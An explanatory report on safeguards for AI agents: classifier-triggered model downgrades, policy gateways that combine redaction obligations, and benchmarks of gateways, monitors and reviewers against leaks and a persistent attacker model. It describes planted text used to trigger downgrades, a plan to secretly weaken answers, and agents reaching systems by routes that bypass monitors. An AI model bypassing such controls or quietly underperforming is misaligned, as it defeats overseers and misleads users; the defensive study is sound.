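Two AI developers apply the same idea to the choice of model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated classifiers check every request to its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models. If a classifier flags a request about offensive hacking techniques, the service runs it again on the less capable Opus 4.8. Flagged requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 5. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* tells developers that requests its systems flag as risky cybersecurity work may fall back to GPT-5.2.

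Switching to a weaker model is a looser kind of downgrade than issuing a smaller refund. The weaker model's answer is not a subset of the stronger model's answer, and nobody can undo it once the user has read it. The developer relies on the weaker model being less useful for serious harm.

Wrongly flagging a harmless request does less harm if it leads to a downgrade instead of a refusal. Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on Fable 5 are intentionally broad, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once triggered a switch to a weaker model. Someone asking that loses little by getting the weaker model's answer. A developer can therefore set a classifier to flag more requests, and so catch more dangerous ones, than would be tolerable if every flag meant a refusal.

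Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar checks for Opus 5 and 5.5. They cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. An attacker might use this to slow down someone else's agent by planting suspicious text in a web page. Any gateway that downgrades calls based on the content of results is open to the same attack.

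Users see a notice when the model changes, and a label shows which model answered. If they turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the request or send it to a weaker model. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to opt in to automatic switching. Until they do, a flagged request stops and returns a reason.

Anthropic first planned to keep one of these safeguards invisible. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Fable 5's technical documentation described a policy of making the model less effective at requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. A researcher could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best work, and might have built on it. After public criticism, Anthropic told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and announced that such requests would visibly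 fall back to Opus 4.8.

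## Combining several obligations on one call

Several rules often match the same call. When the support agent calls `list_customers`, a rule from the shop's privacy officer may remove card numbers, one from the database team may cap results at 50 records, and one from the agent's developers may limit results to British customers. Each rule permits the call and attaches its own obligations. The decision point has to combine these obligations into one set of instructions, and the result should not depend on which rule it loaded first.

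### When order changes the result

Some obligations can run in any order. Removing `card_number` and then `email` leaves the same record as removing `email` first. Order can matter for masks that rewrite text. Suppose one rule replaces customers' names in the notes with their account numbers, and another hides account numbers. If the hiding rule runs first on the note "Tom Birch rang about his refund," the other rule then replaces his name with an account number that stays visible.

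| Order of the masks | What the agent reads |
|---|---|
| Names, then account numbers | "[ACCOUNT] rang about his refund." |
| Account numbers, then names | "A-20418 rang about his refund." |

If the gateway looks for account numbers first, it finds none, and the rule for names then inserts one that nothing removes.

Logging has a similar problem. If the gateway logs the result before redaction, anyone who can read the log can read the card numbers. If it logs the result afterwards, the log shows what the agent received, but an investigator can't use it to check what the gateway removed. A shop could reasonably want either, so the rule should specify which version to log, for example with an obligation called `log_released_result`, instead of just requiring the gateway to "log the result".

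### The policy plan

Millstone and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not treating obligations as a list of actions to run in turn. Their decision point sorts the terms by the part of the exchange they affect, and combines each part separately. The result is the policy plan

Π = (*g*, *ρ*, *η*).

Here *g* is the gate result, which is deny, hold or permit. The shaped request *ρ* contains the query, the record limit and, for a write, the arguments. The response treatment *η* contains a test for which records to keep, a list of fields to keep, and the masks.

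A denied call has no *ρ* or *η*, because the gateway sends and receives nothing. A held call has a shaped request, which waits for approval, but no response treatment. Only a permitted call has all three parts.

The gateway always applies the parts of a plan in the same order, so a rule that filters records runs before a rule that strips fields, even if the stripping rule was written first.

### Meets

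Within each part, the decision point combines the rules by taking their *meet*. A restriction *x* is at least as strict as *y*, written *x* ≤ *y*, if *y* allows everything *x* allows. The meet of several restrictions is the most permissive result that satisfies all of them.

If one rule caps results at 50 records and another at 20, the meet is 20. A limit of 50 would break the second rule, and a limit of 10 would be stricter than either rule requires. The other parts work in the same way:

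- Gate results have the order deny < hold < permit, so one hold among several permits makes the result a hold, and one deny makes it a deny.
- For query conditions, the meet is *q*₁ AND *q*₂.
- For record limits, it is min(*n*₁, *n*₂).
- For lists of allowed fields, it is the intersection *F*₁ ∩ *F*₂.

Some terms have no obvious meet. Suppose one rule holds a refund for the refund manager's approval, with a deadline of an hour, and another holds it for the fraud team's approval until the end of the day. Neither approver is stricter than the other. Millstone and colleagues require the gateway to refuse the call unless such settings have one fixed interpretation. The shop could demand both approvals before the earlier deadline if someone writes a rule for it.

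### Owner policy and agent policy

Whoever is responsible for the data writes the *owner policy*, which sets the most that any agent may receive. A separate *agent policy* covers one registered agent and may only narrow what the owner policy allows.

Every call is denied by default, and only a permit in the owner policy can make it eligible to proceed. The agent policy can leave that permit unchanged, change it to a hold or a deny, or add restrictions. If an agent has no policy, only the owner policy applies. The credential that the gateway presents to the tool also limits the call. For example, a call permitted to issue a refund can't do so if the credential is read-only.

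An owner can set terms by risk rating instead of naming each agent. In the prototype, each field has a ceiling on a five-level scale, and an agent receives the field only if its vulnerability rating is no higher. The production system rates several risks separately, including how easily planted text can steer the agent and how many customers' systems it can reach. An AI agent confined to one customer may be easier to steer than a human administrator who serves many customers, but the administrator can reach more systems. Neither is safer overall, so each field needs a limit on both risks.

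Adding a rule can give the agent access to more data, because Cedar allows a request if any permit matches and no prohibition does. If one rule in the owner's policy lets through records of British customers and someone adds another that lets through records of French customers, the agent receives both groups. The owner's policy and the agent's policy combine more strictly, since a record has to pass both.

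The wrapper around Cedar collects the terms annotated on every matching permit, so a redaction attached to one permit still applies even if another is unconditional.

### Two policies for the customer list

Suppose the owner policy for `list_customers` allows 50 records with the name, a masked email address and the notes. The support agent's own policy allows 20 records with the name and card number. The agent asks for 500 customers in Leeds.

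| Part of the plan | Agent's request | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Query | `city = Leeds` | No condition | No condition | `city = Leeds` |
| Record limit | 500 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields | | `name`, `email`, `notes` | `name`, `card_number` | `name` |
| Masks | | Mask `email` | None | Nothing left to mask |

The agent receives at most 20 records, each containing only a name. Listing `card_number` in the agent policy has no effect, because the owner never granted that field. The agent doesn't receive the notes because the agent policy leaves them out.

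This result is safe but almost useless, since the support agent can no longer see who complained about a damaged parcel. The developer who wrote the agent policy probably expected it to grant access to card numbers, and taking meets cannot detect that kind of mistake. The decision point should therefore warn about any field outside the owner's list when it loads the policy. Millstone and colleagues describe a production tool that previews a policy's scope and effects for its author.

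### Three propositions about the plan

Millstone and colleagues prove three propositions about plans built in this way.

The order of the rules does not affect the plan. "And", minimum and intersection give the same answer however the decision point arranges or groups their inputs. For example,

min(50, min(20, 30)) = min(30, min(50, 20)) = 20.

Duplicates are harmless too, because two rules that cap a result at 20 have the same effect as one.

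An added restriction never widens the plan. If *M* is the meet of the existing restrictions and *r* is a new one, then

*M* ∧ *r* ≤ *M*,

where ∧ stands for the meet. Adding a cap of 30 to a cap of 20 changes nothing, and adding a cap of 10 lowers the limit. This holds only once the owner has permitted the call, because the owner's first permit turns a denial into access. It also excludes extra permits within the same policy, such as the rule for French customers.

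The agent policy never exceeds the owner's ceiling. If *S* is the owner policy and *A* the agent policy, then

Π(*S*, *A*) ≤ Π(*S*).

The agent policy cannot create a permit, and all its other terms add restrictions, so the previous proposition applies to each of them.

The proofs rest on five assumptions:

- The platform supplies the agent's identity, and every call and result passes through the gateway.
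- The policies, the schema, the credential and any facts the decision point looks up stay fixed while it computes the plan, and the gateway denies any call without an owner permit.
- Each operation does what the model says it does. The database must really join conditions with "and", which the mock database in the tests by Millstone and colleagues sometimes failed to do, and the gateway must cut the list itself if the tool ignores the limit.
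- The gateway drops fields from a write or lowers numbers in it only where the schema declares that safe.
- The gateway sends nothing for a held call, and rules about past calls read one settled record of them.

The propositions compare plans, not the records they return. Suppose the owner's plan returns the first 50 customers in alphabetical order, and the agent policy adds `city = York`. The narrower plan may return a York customer outside those 50. This gives the agent no new permission, because it could have reached that record by requesting later pages. The propositions also cover only one call at a time, so they do not limit what an agent can learn by combining several calls.

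A proof about the model does not show that a particular policy or program follows it. Cedar's analysis tool can compare two sets of permit-or-forbid rules and find rules that never take effect, but it does not interpret the annotations. As a result, the tool can find no difference between two policies even though only one removes `card_number`. Millstone and colleagues propose extending the analysis to cover such terms, but have not done so.

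### A fixed sequence for text masks

Masks don't fit this ordering, because two partial masks can each reveal something the other hides, so neither is stricter. One might turn Ana Ruiz's email address into `a***`, and another into `***@example.com`. Full redaction is stricter than both.

Millstone and colleagues have the gateway run masks in a fixed order set by the schema. If any rule redacts a value completely, the gateway ignores the partial masks for that value. Replacement text must not trigger a later mask. For example, if a later rule masks account numbers, an earlier rule can't replace a customer's name with an account number and would have to insert something like `[CUSTOMER]` instead.

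The fixed sequence makes the result independent of rule order, but it does not guarantee that another mask reveals less. Tom Birch's note says "Rang to say use 5555 5555 5555 4444 from now on", and a rule for 16-digit card numbers replaces the whole number. Suppose the shop adds a rule that hides four-digit PINs after the word "use", and the schema places it first:

| Masks | What the agent reads |
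|---|---|
| Card rule only | "Rang to say use [CARD] from now on." |
| PIN rule, then card rule | "Rang to say use [PIN] 5555 5555 4444 from now on." |

The card rule now finds only 12 digits and doesn't mask them, so adding the extra mask has exposed three quarters of the number. Running the rules for longer patterns first would prevent this leak, but the shop should still test the whole sequence whenever it adds a mask.

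### How XACML collects obligations

XACML leaves more of this choice to the policy author, who picks a *combining algorithm*, a procedure for turning the results of several rules or policies into one decision. OASIS's 2024 draft, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, specifies that an obligation passes from a rule to the policy that contains it, and on to any enclosing policy, only while the result at each level matches the final decision. When the final decision is a permit, the gateway receives obligations only from rules and policies that also returned permit.

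The decision point must also have evaluated those rules, and some algorithms stop before evaluating every rule. Suppose two rules permit the call to `list_customers` and no rule denies it. Rule A requires the gateway to remove card numbers, and rule B requires it to mask email addresses.

| Combining algorithm | Obligations that reach the gateway |
|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Both |
| Permit-overrides | Only those of the rule that the decision point evaluates first |
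| Ordered-permit-overrides | Only those of the rule listed first |
| First-applicable | Only those of the rule listed first |

Under deny-overrides, the decision point must check every rule before permitting the call, because any of them might deny it. Under permit-overrides, one permit is enough. The rules can run in any order, and OASIS warns that the resulting list of obligations is "not deterministic". The same call could therefore return card numbers one time and full email addresses another. The ordered version of permit-overrides makes the outcome repeatable but still loses one of the two protections.

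An organization that attaches redaction to its permit rules should use deny-overrides. But the algorithm stops at the first denial, so if two rules deny a call and each requires an alert, the gateway may send only one. With the ordered version of the algorithm, the gateway at least sends the same alert every time.

XACML collects obligations without merging them. If one rule caps the result at 50 records and another at 20, the gateway receives both caps and has to apply the lower one itself.

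In XACML, combining the owner policy and the agent policy under deny-overrides lets either one deny a call, but it doesn't fully reproduce the owner's ceiling. If the owner policy has no rule about `delete_customer`, it returns "not applicable", which the algorithm skips, so a permit in the agent policy is enough to allow the deletion. The shop can prevent this by wrapping the owner policy in *deny-unless-permit*, which returns deny when it finds no permit. The wrapper should contain only that policy, because deny-unless-permit stops at the first permit and would lose the obligations of any others.

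OASIS has since reorganised the standard. The draft *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026) moves the core model out of XML so that other formats, such as JSON, can use it. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) defines the XML form of that model. The ACAL draft keeps the deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable combining algorithms, so policy authors still have to choose among them.

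### Duties that contradict each other

Collecting every obligation can produce a set that no gateway can discharge. Suppose an accounting rule requires the gateway to keep the full record behind every refund, and a privacy rule requires it to delete the customer's personal data once the refund is complete. Because a permit is valid only if the gateway discharges all its obligations, the two rules together forbid every refund, even though each permits refunds on its own.

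The gateway may not detect the conflict until after the money has moved. It can carry out either obligation alone, so checking them one at a time reveals no problem. The gateway needs a list of obligations that cannot occur together, and should compare each decision with that list before it forwards the call.

Taking a meet does not resolve the contradiction, because the accounting rule, "keep the full record", is not a restriction. Combined with a rule that removes personal data, it would have no effect, even though nobody had decided that the removal rule should take priority.

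More precise wording removes many of these conflicts. For example, the accounting rule could apply to a locked archive and the privacy rule to the support system, so the gateway could follow both. If both rules cover the same copy, somebody has to decide which takes precedence.

### Priorities between named rules

AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, lets a policy author record such a decision as a separate rule. In one example, an organisation forbids agents to export regulated datasets. Another rule permits the export if the agent presents a credential from a compliance authority named in the policy. Both rules match an agent with that credential, and a separate statement ranks the permission above the prohibition.

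A priority can also rank a dispensation above an obligation. In the banking example, the exemption for certain customers ranks above the duty to file a report. The shop could likewise suspend the duty to delete personal data for as long as the accounting rules require it to keep the record.

Joshi and colleagues contrast this with XACML, where an algorithm applies to a whole group of rules, and with Cedar, where a prohibition always overrides a permit. They claim that simpler policy engines cannot express the export policy. That claim is too strong for the decision itself, since a Cedar author can write the exception into the prohibition with an `unless` clause. But the exception is then no longer a separate, named statement that an auditor can find and a higher authority can control.

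Using priorities also means losing a useful guarantee. Under the scheme of Millstone and colleagues, adding a restriction can never widen access, but adding a priority can lift an existing prohibition. In a design with two tiers, only the owner should be able to write priorities that override the owner's rules. Joshi and colleagues list as unsolved the related problem of how a lower authority could extend a higher authority's rules without overriding them. The agent policies of Millstone and colleagues cover only the easier case, in which the lower authority restricts access further.

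Rankings can also have gaps and loops. Ten rules form 45 pairs, and an author may overlook a conflicting pair, or rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their policy language does not yet have a tool for checking policies for conflicts. The gateway can apply most redaction rules together, so the shop can rank only the obligations that exclude each other.

### Refused calls and other rules' budgets

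Suppose the support agent has reached its daily limit of 200 records but still has ten tokens in its call bucket. It calls `list_customers` again, and the gateway refuses. If refused calls use tokens, ten quick retries empty the bucket, and the agent has to wait before it can issue a refund that the policy allows. If they don't, the agent can retry without limit, and so can an attacker probing the rules.

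The cumulative limits that Millstone and colleagues designed leave this question open, and it also makes the order of the checks matter again. If a call is within the rate limit but over the record budget, the gateway refuses it in either order. But the refused call uses up a token if the gateway checks the rate first and updates the count immediately, and not if it checks the record budget first. The order therefore changes the remaining allowance, which may change the decision on the next call.

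In XACML, whether a denied call counts toward a rate limit depends on where the policy author attaches the counting obligation. OASIS does not allow custom functions in a policy to have side effects, because it cannot guarantee the order of evaluation, so the enforcement point has to do the counting as an obligation. If the author attaches that obligation to a permitting rule and another rule denies the call, the obligation never reaches the gateway and the call isn't counted. To count every attempt, the author can attach the obligation to the outermost policy and have it apply to both permits and denials.

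A call rate limit should count every attempt, since its purpose is to slow the agent down, but a budget for records or money should count only what the agent receives or spends. For example, the shop might allow 1,000 dollars of refunds per agent each day and 100 dollars per customer. If the gateway deducts an 80-dollar refund from the agent's budget before the customer's limit blocks it, twelve such blocked calls use up 960 dollars of the budget even though no refund is paid. The gateway should reserve the amount in both budgets in one step, and release both reservations if any rule blocks the call.

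## What has been measured

The most detailed evidence on obligations comes from a benchmark that Millstone and colleagues ran on their released prototype. The benchmark has 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira, which tracks work on software projects, and ServiceNow, which handles support requests inside companies. Each trial began with a fresh copy of the invented records in both systems. Because the researchers controlled the systems, they could log exactly what entered the model's context and what changed in the data.

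The policy calls for the gateway to act on nearly every task. The gateway should let five tasks through unchanged, let 54 through after altering the request or the result, hold two, and deny ten.

### How the benchmark worked

The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, each in three set-ups:

- The *raw agent* had a short prompt describing its role and tools.
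- The *prompted agent* also had six rules about handling data.
- The *agent with a gateway* had the same six rules, and its calls passed through the gateway.

That makes twelve conditions. Five more, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested the gateway without the prompt rules, three partial versions of the gateway, and a reviewer model in place of a gateway. The researchers ran each of the 71 tasks three times in each of the 17 conditions, for a total of 3,621 trials.

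The main security outcome is a *trace failure*. A trial counts as one if the logs show that protected data entered the model's context, that the final answer contained an exact protected value, or that a forbidden change took effect.

Two outcomes measure usefulness. A task is *fulfilled* if the agent did what the user asked, even if the policy forbade it. It is *safe and useful* if the agent finished the permitted work with the expected tools, had no trace failure and did not reveal a protected fact in different words. Language models judged whether the agent had fulfilled the task and whether it had revealed a protected fact indirectly.

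### Results across four models

| Outcome | Raw agent | Prompted agent | Prompted agent with gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

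The prompt rules made the agents' answers much more discreet but hardly changed what the agents read or did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that its agents generally recognised the risk of leaking data, but that this awareness did not reliably constrain their messages or tool calls.

The fall in trace failures is partly due to how the researchers defined them. Without a gateway, a tool that returns a full record puts the protected field in the agent's context, and the trial counts as a failure whatever the agent does next. The zero in the second row therefore shows mainly that the gateway's code works. The next two rows compare the gateway with prompt rules more fairly, because a prompted agent can still choose what to write and what to change. There, the gateway reduced the failure rate from 3.7 to 0.2 per cent and from 5.5 per cent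 to zero. The remaining 0.2 per cent is two answers in which agents worked out an email address from information they were allowed to see.

The gateway also reduced the share of fulfilled tasks, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. No agent behind it fulfilled any of the twelve tasks that the policy holds or denies, because the scoring counted the forbidden operation as part of the job. The agents fulfilled 90.0 per cent of the five unchanged tasks and 71.7 per cent of the 54 altered ones, so the total is

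(5 × 90.0 + 54 × 71.7 + 12 × 0) / 71 = 60.9 per cent.

Even if the prompted agents had completed those twelve tasks every time, the tasks would account for only 16.9 points (12/71) of the 18.2-point drop. The gateway therefore probably also interfered with some permitted work.

### Why the paired estimate is smaller

The fall from 57.6 to 0.2 per cent is 57.4 percentage points, but the researchers' main estimate of the effect is 41.2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. Both figures are correct, and they differ because they weight the tasks differently.

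Many of the 71 tasks are variants of one another, so the researchers grouped them into 35 *clusters*, one for each scenario. Of these, 23 contain a single task and the largest contains 12. In the table, every trial has equal weight, so the largest cluster counts twelve times as much as a single-task one. The paired estimate compares each task with itself, with and without the gateway, then averages within each cluster and finally across clusters:

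effect = (1/*K*) Σ*c* [average over tasks *t* in cluster *c* of *p*₀(*t*) − *p*₁(*t*)],

where *K* is the number of clusters, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the failure rates without and with the gateway.

Suppose a gateway cuts failures by 90 points in a cluster of 12 tasks and by 10 points in each of four single-task clusters. The average over tasks is (12 × 90 + 4 × 10) / 16 = 70 points, but the average over clusters is (90 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 26 points. The average over clusters better predicts how the gateway would do in a new scenario, because the 12 tasks are versions of one request and their results aren't independent.

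The gateway did better in 23 of the 34 clusters with usable data and tied in the other 11. The estimate stayed between 39.4 and 42.4 points when any single cluster was left out. Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points on the paired measure, with an interval from 9.5 to 35.2. The gain is positive because so many of the tasks finished by prompted agents also involved a trace failure.

### Adding the controls one layer at a time

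To find out which controls mattered, the researchers added them in stages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt rules. A trial counted as "protected" if it had no trace failure.

| Controls in force | Protected | Safe and useful | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only record controls | 46.7% | 21.8% | 75.1% |
| Stripping of fields added | 69.4% | 37.6% | 70.0% |
| Masking of fields and a write guard added | 88.6% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
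| Masking of patterns added (full gateway) | 100.0% | 63.0% | 66.2% |

Record controls decide whether a call may run, narrow its query and filter out whole records. By themselves, they added little to the 38.1 per cent of trials in which the same prompted agent had no trace failure without a gateway. They cannot hide anything inside a permitted record. Stripping then removed protected notes, masking hid email addresses, and the write guard removed fields the agent was not allowed to change. The researchers added masking and the write guard together, so the results can't separate their effects.

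Pattern masking caught credentials in the remaining text. The 100 per cent figure applies only to the secrets in these tasks, not to recall in general. Credentials often have rigid formats, which suit pattern rules.

The prompt rules made little difference to the gateway's effect on this model. The gateway cut trace failures from 59.5 to 1.0 per cent without the rules and from 61.9 per cent to zero with them.

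### A reviewer model and a persistent attacker

In another condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 read each message the agent wrote and either passed or replaced it. The agent's tool calls did not go through a gateway. Trace failures occurred in 58.6 per cent of trials, and 19.7 per cent of trials were both safe and useful, compared with 63.0 per cent with the full gateway. The reviews took 930 extra model calls, and Haiku sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal.

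A better reviewer would not have closed the gap, because a reviewer that sees only messages cannot remove data from the agent's context or undo a change. A reviewer could still be useful behind a gateway, where it might catch an email address that the agent had inferred. Millstone and colleagues did not test a reviewer and a gateway together.

On 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker that could rephrase its request after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs against prompted agents (74.9 per cent) and in 2 of 227 against agents with a gateway (0.9 per cent). A software fault cut short another 9 runs against prompted agents and 13 against agents with a gateway. If all 13 had failed, the gateway rate would have been 15 in 240, or 6.3 per cent. But the attacker did not know the gateway's policy or probe the software that connects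 the gateway to the tools, so a better-informed attacker might succeed more often.

### Limits of the benchmark

Millstone and colleagues work for the company behind the production version, so they have an interest in the outcome. However, they set the tasks, prompts and scoring rules before the run, and released the transcripts and analysis code for others to check.

The choice of tasks limits the results more. An organisation considering a gateway needs to know how often it would interfere with ordinary work, but only five tasks involve a call that should pass unchanged. Such calls might make up most of the shop agent's work. The benchmark shows what happens when a policy requires intervention, but it cannot give a general rate of wrongful refusals.

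Faults in the test seem to matter less. Excluding the 116 trials in which the simulated database mishandled joined queries changes the estimated reduction in trace failures from 41.2 to 40.5 points. Some trials also lack a security outcome, and assigning the missing outcomes in the most and least favourable ways gives a range of 33.8 to 43.1 points.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, judged usefulness, and no person checked their judgements. GPT-5 was also one of the agents. In 87.2 per cent of trials, the judges agreed on whether the agent had fulfilled the task. The gain in safe and useful completion is 19.1 points with GPT-5's judgements, so both judges show a gain, but its size differs.

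The benchmark provides evidence mostly about redaction, with some about changes to writes. It does not cover rate limits, budgets, lowered arguments or calls that run after approval.

### FORGE: denial with an explanation

Other systems mainly allow or deny calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. Policy authors write rules in Datalog, a logic language. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. FORGE can also add a credential to an outgoing web request, but it usually denies a call that violates a rule and returns an explanation.

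Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. They ran three models on 164 airline and retail tasks, with four trials per task, for a total of 1,968 trials with FORGE and the same number without it. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on retail tasks, though one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

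FORGE denied 246 calls across 199 trials, and the agents still completed the task in 160 of those trials. This supports part of the sceptic's case for finer rules and a retry. A clear refusal is often enough when an agent can correct its own call. In 22 of the denied calls, the agent had tried to add bags the customer had not requested. A gateway could have lowered the number of bags to zero instead of refusing the call, but the experiment did not compare the two approaches.

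Refusing and retrying takes time, though. In another test, FORGE blocked 40 calls to a drug database by agents that had not obtained approval. In all 15 trials the agents then got approval and reached the right answer, but the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. The difference is roughly three seconds per blocked call, mostly from additional model steps. A gateway that could meet the requirement itself would avoid those steps.

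Denials can also stop legitimate work. On the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark, one FORGE policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. The loss of completed tasks depends heavily on the policy and the test. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites revised results for Progent, which checks calls against rules on their arguments. Successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent.

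One of FORGE's demonstrations comes close to redaction. A manager's agent asks a personal agent when Alex is free, and the draft answer mentions his doctor's appointments. FORGE denies the answer and instructs the model to remove the reasons, and the second draft gives only the times. One model does the editing and another checks it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss a disclosure, but they do not measure how often this happens.

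### Aegis: scanning the arguments

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that searches a call's arguments for signs of attack, such as database commands hidden in a text field, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. In the paper's test, the system blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). All six were database queries that used the word OR, which also appears in a common attack.

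Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from known techniques, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the system would stop new ones. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, a system that misses 6 per cent of attacks would stop all 48 about one time in twenty. If false alarms occurred independently at the reported rate, an agent that made 20 calls per task would have at least one call wrongly flagged in about a fifth of its tasks.

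Aegis also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but the evaluation does not test the limit.

Both systems provide evidence about intercepting calls, deciding quickly and refusing bad ones, but not about whether a record is still useful after redaction or whether a budget holds when calls arrive at the same time. ActGov, from Zhang and colleagues, uses "obligations" in a different sense. Its "procedural obligations" are prerequisites that must be satisfied before a call can run, so its test results are also about allowing and denying calls.

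### How long a decision takes

| System | What the researchers timed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | The decision at the monitor, with 32 agents running at once | 0.19 ms |
| FORGE | The same decision, timed from the agent's software | 0.72 ms |
| Aegis | The whole interception, on a local machine | 8.3 ms |

Aegis took at most 23.1 milliseconds per call for 99 per cent of calls. Both systems are faster than a language model, which often takes a second or more for each step.

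Palumbo and colleagues also replayed recorded requests and reached about 24,000 decisions a second, which would be enough for 120,000 agents averaging 12 calls a minute each. The replay used a fixed graph already in memory and left out graph updates, tool calls and the agents' own software, so a live system would handle fewer.

None of these times includes redacting a result. A gateway that redacts has to receive the whole response, parse it, search the text and rebuild it, and a detector that uses a language model would take far longer than 8 milliseconds. Millstone and colleagues did not measure their gateway's delay and note only that it makes no extra model calls.

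### How agents react to refusals and limits

An agent that hits a rate limit often gives up. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 24 scenarios in which a tool refused a call because of a rate limit. When the error message was "Wait before retrying", the models recovered in an average of 6 per cent of trials. When the message included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the tool to call again, they recovered in 88 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate rose from 11 to 89 per cent.

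Retry loops were therefore not the main problem in this test. A likely explanation is that a model cannot wait by itself, so it treats an instruction to wait as the end of its work. When the wait is short, the shop's gateway should name `list_customers` in the message and tell the agent to call it again.

Explanations also help after other refusals, but less. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), feedback on denied calls reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. The share of denied actions that an agent later corrected and completed rose from 5.5 to 9.1 per cent. That is much lower than the share of FORGE trials that succeeded after a denial, but the two figures measure different things, because an agent can complete its task without making the denied call, and some denied calls should never run.

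Wrong refusals are harder to recover from. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compares two guards on calls that change data. One blocked 7.1 per cent of the calls it checked, and 91.7 per cent of the conversations with a block still ended safely. The stricter guard blocked 32.2 per cent, and only 64.6 per cent of its conversations with a block ended safely. In 101 harmless conversations, the stricter guard never approved a call that the agent was entitled to make, and 100 of those conversations failed.

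Agents sometimes ignore warnings they can override. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested notices that stopped a call once but let it run if the agent repeated it. The agents overrode 8 of 30 notices, but the number of conversations with a wrongful change still fell from 54 to 44 in 100. Such notices suit duties that a policy author would class as advice, but the shop would have to accept some leaks if it used one to protect card numbers.

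### Redacted results and substituted actions

There is much less evidence on how agents handle a result with something missing. The 71.7 per cent fulfilment rate on altered tasks in the benchmark by Millstone and colleagues combines several kinds of change and doesn't show how often an agent mistook a partial list for a complete one.

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) describes a method that could test this more directly. The method removes one fact that bears on safety from every ordinary tool result that would reveal it, and leaves the rest of each result intact. It can use two versions of the same scenario in which the hidden fact differs. For example, if the shop's gateway hid whether an order had already been refunded, an agent that issued a refund in both versions would wrongly pay a second refund in one of them. A good agent would look for the missing fact elsewhere or ask someone.

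When a gateway withholds the receipt for a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, much as after a timeout. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models retry safely by reusing an idempotency key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the message labelled a second key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two related models reused the valid key every time. If the gateway attaches the key itself, a safe retry doesn't depend on how the model interprets a label.

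None of these experiments tests a downgrade such as saving a refund as a draft. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that, in its model of irreversible tool calls, letting a gate substitute actions does not increase the range of policies it can enforce. Under further assumptions, substitution can make the agent's work more useful. A trial of downgrades should therefore compare them with plain refusals, and count how many drafts staff approve and how many customers eventually receive the right amount.

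### Calls that bypass the gateway

All these security figures assume complete mediation, meaning that every tool call is checked. In the benchmark by Millstone and colleagues, the researchers' own tool software sent every agent call to the gateway. In real deployments, some calls can bypass the check. FORGE covers only the software that its developers have connected to the monitor, and Aegis does not protect against calls made outside its client library.

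*ActPlane* (2026) reports testing a monitor in the operating system on 106 tasks in which an unprotected agent had done something unsafe. The monitor stopped 78 of the unsafe actions, but the other 28 went ahead without triggering a policy, some by routes the monitor did not observe. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had reached outside systems by paths the companies had not meant to leave open.

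A failure rate of 0.2 per cent therefore applies only to agents whose every call and result passes through the gateway.
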